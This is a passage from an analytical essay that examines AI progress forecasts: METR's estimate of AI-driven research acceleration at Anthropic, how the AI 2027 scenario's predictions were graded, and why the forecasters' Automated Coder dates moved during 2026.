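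Kwa and Lifland agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better guide by the end of 2026, though perhaps not on how likely that was. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave uplift more weight than time horizon or revenue, because its value at the milestone is "much less uncertain". Kwa was therefore right about which variable to extrapolate. Lifland's doubts about the data also held up, since the August estimates of present uplift still ranged from 1.04 to 4 and relied on staff surveys. METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. By July, Kwa himself preferred to start from the amount of code researchers produce, which also reflects how useful they find extra code.

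### Why the past is a poor test

Forecasters can often back-test a model by starting it in an earlier year and comparing its output with what happened next. Kwa would like to do this but thinks it probably isn't feasible because AI automated so little research before 2025.

If AI did 5% of research tasks in 2024, research labour would have been about 5% more productive. With an exponent of 0.25 on labour, software would then have improved 1.3% faster. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far too widely to detect an effect that small. A model in which automation takes off in 2027 could therefore fit the years before 2025 as well as one in which it doesn't take off until 2045.

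METR's November estimate of progress at Anthropic was the first real chance to test such models, but forecasters can't interpret it without assuming a value for one of the unmeasured variables. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from the doubling of overall progress. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the doubling, so she inferred that software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. She then assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. On that assumption, labour must be four to nine times as productive. She raised this to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

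METR's simpler model has a much lower exponent on labour, between about 0.1 and 0.35. If software is improving 2.5 times as fast, and labour explains all of it, the exponents imply very different things:

| Exponent on labour | Increase in labour productivity | Share of research tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6-fold | 84% |
| 0.35 | 14-fold | 93% |
| 0.2 | 98-fold | 99% |
| 0.1 | 9,500-fold | 99.99% |

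With an exponent of 0.2, AI would already have reached the milestone that the simpler model puts in 2032. This is hard to reconcile with a reported uplift of 12. Either the exponent is higher than most of METR's range, or something besides labour is speeding up the software, or the measurement overstates the acceleration. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, labour's share had little effect on the date because labour and compute both grow quickly, but it greatly affects how to interpret the November estimate.

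Both of the other explanations have supporters. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that extra computing power for experiments is a likely cause, and that METR's evidence about training compute would not rule it out. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7.

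### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project has a partial substitute for a back-test. *AI 2027* made dated predictions about benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and other quantities, so its forecasters can compare the pace of events with the scenario's. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. By August, the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%.

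Some of the February results were:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025. The scenario had predicted a rise from 72% to 85%.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario had valuations of that size in June.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the timeline model at AI 2027's speed, but at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph on the website.

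The overall figure depends on how the forecasters combine such results. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. An event set 24 months into the scenario would arrive after 41 months at 58% of the scenario's pace, and after 29 months at 84%. The August evaluation dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, so new data may not explain all of the rise since February.

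Grading is a fair test of the scenario's observable predictions, but a much weaker test of the variables inside the model, because revenue can be on schedule whatever the values of β or the taste slope. The forecasters graded only one internal variable, the research speedup, and they did so by comparing one of their own judgements with another. It was well behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its value in early 2025.

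Even a prediction that can be observed may not test the ability it is meant to represent. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons than the benchmarks do. At 80% success, the scenario's horizon was 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. The faulty graph may explain part of this gap, but AI's performance on ordinary research work could be far below the model's path even if results on METR's benchmark were close to it.

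### How the dates have moved

The forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder have moved a long way in a year:

| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model replaced the AI 2027 models |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizon |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New anchors and other changes to the model |
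| November 2026 | 2027 or earlier | 2027 or earlier | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

(The November dates are inferred. The forecasters announced 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which comes after the Automated Coder.)

Most of the April change came from new data. Kokotajlo and colleagues had estimated that time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Based on METR's revised measurements and results for new AI systems, Kokotajlo lowered this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon, which was a judgement, but at one doubling every 4 months this brings his date forward by only about six months, even on an exponential curve. Lifland's date moved at least as far, apparently without such a cut.

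The forecast dates hardly moved in August, when the model changed a great deal. They moved much more in November, when Lifland and colleagues kept the August model and its parameter ranges but filtered the runs. They then looked for reasons the model had been wrong, including its parameter values and structure, but reached no strong conclusions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the new dates moved in the right direction but asked why anyone should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. He thought forecasters should have reacted earlier, because the companies had been describing their fast internal progress for months. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

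By contrast, new evidence accounted for only a small part of the five-year delay in the forecasts from the AI 2027 models to the AI Futures Model. Since April 2025, therefore, changes in modelling and judgement have mostly made the dates later, and new data have mostly made them earlier.

### Do the equations help?

Defenders of these models argue that everyone who plans for the future already relies on some forecast of AI, often an unstated assumption that little will change. An explicit model at least lets other people find its guesses and correct them.

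Titotal's critique and Peter Johnson's questions led to corrections because Titotal and Johnson could examine the model, and Kwa could test the effect of removing time horizon. The forecasters could also calculate how surprised they should be in November. Someone with only a hunch about 2028 could more easily have decided afterwards that the news was roughly what they expected.

But publishing a model doesn't ensure that anyone corrects it quickly or that outsiders can check its inputs. The forecasters disclosed the interpolation bug about six months after titotal ran into its effects. Anyone can check how the November forecast uses the 1.7, but outsiders can't check the number itself because of Anthropic's redactions to METR's report.

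The main objection is that equations make guesses seem more reliable than they are. Titotal worried that people were making serious life decisions because of a toy model, and recommended plans that would still work if the forecast were badly wrong. The faulty graph on the AI 2027 website supports the objection, because people compared new data with the graph as if the model had produced it.

The forecasters adjust their model's results. In August, Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same with the AI 2027 model, whose output for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and in August he thought his own median of 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date. If the November forecasts are right, both adjusted the August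 results in the wrong direction.

Kokotajlo's August forecast is better evidence for the objection. He adopted the model's date, changing it by only one month, and became slightly more confident because the three anchors agreed. Less than three months later, METR's estimate fell in the most extreme 4% of his model's runs. The equations had combined his guesses correctly, but the anchors' agreement was little evidence that the guesses were right.
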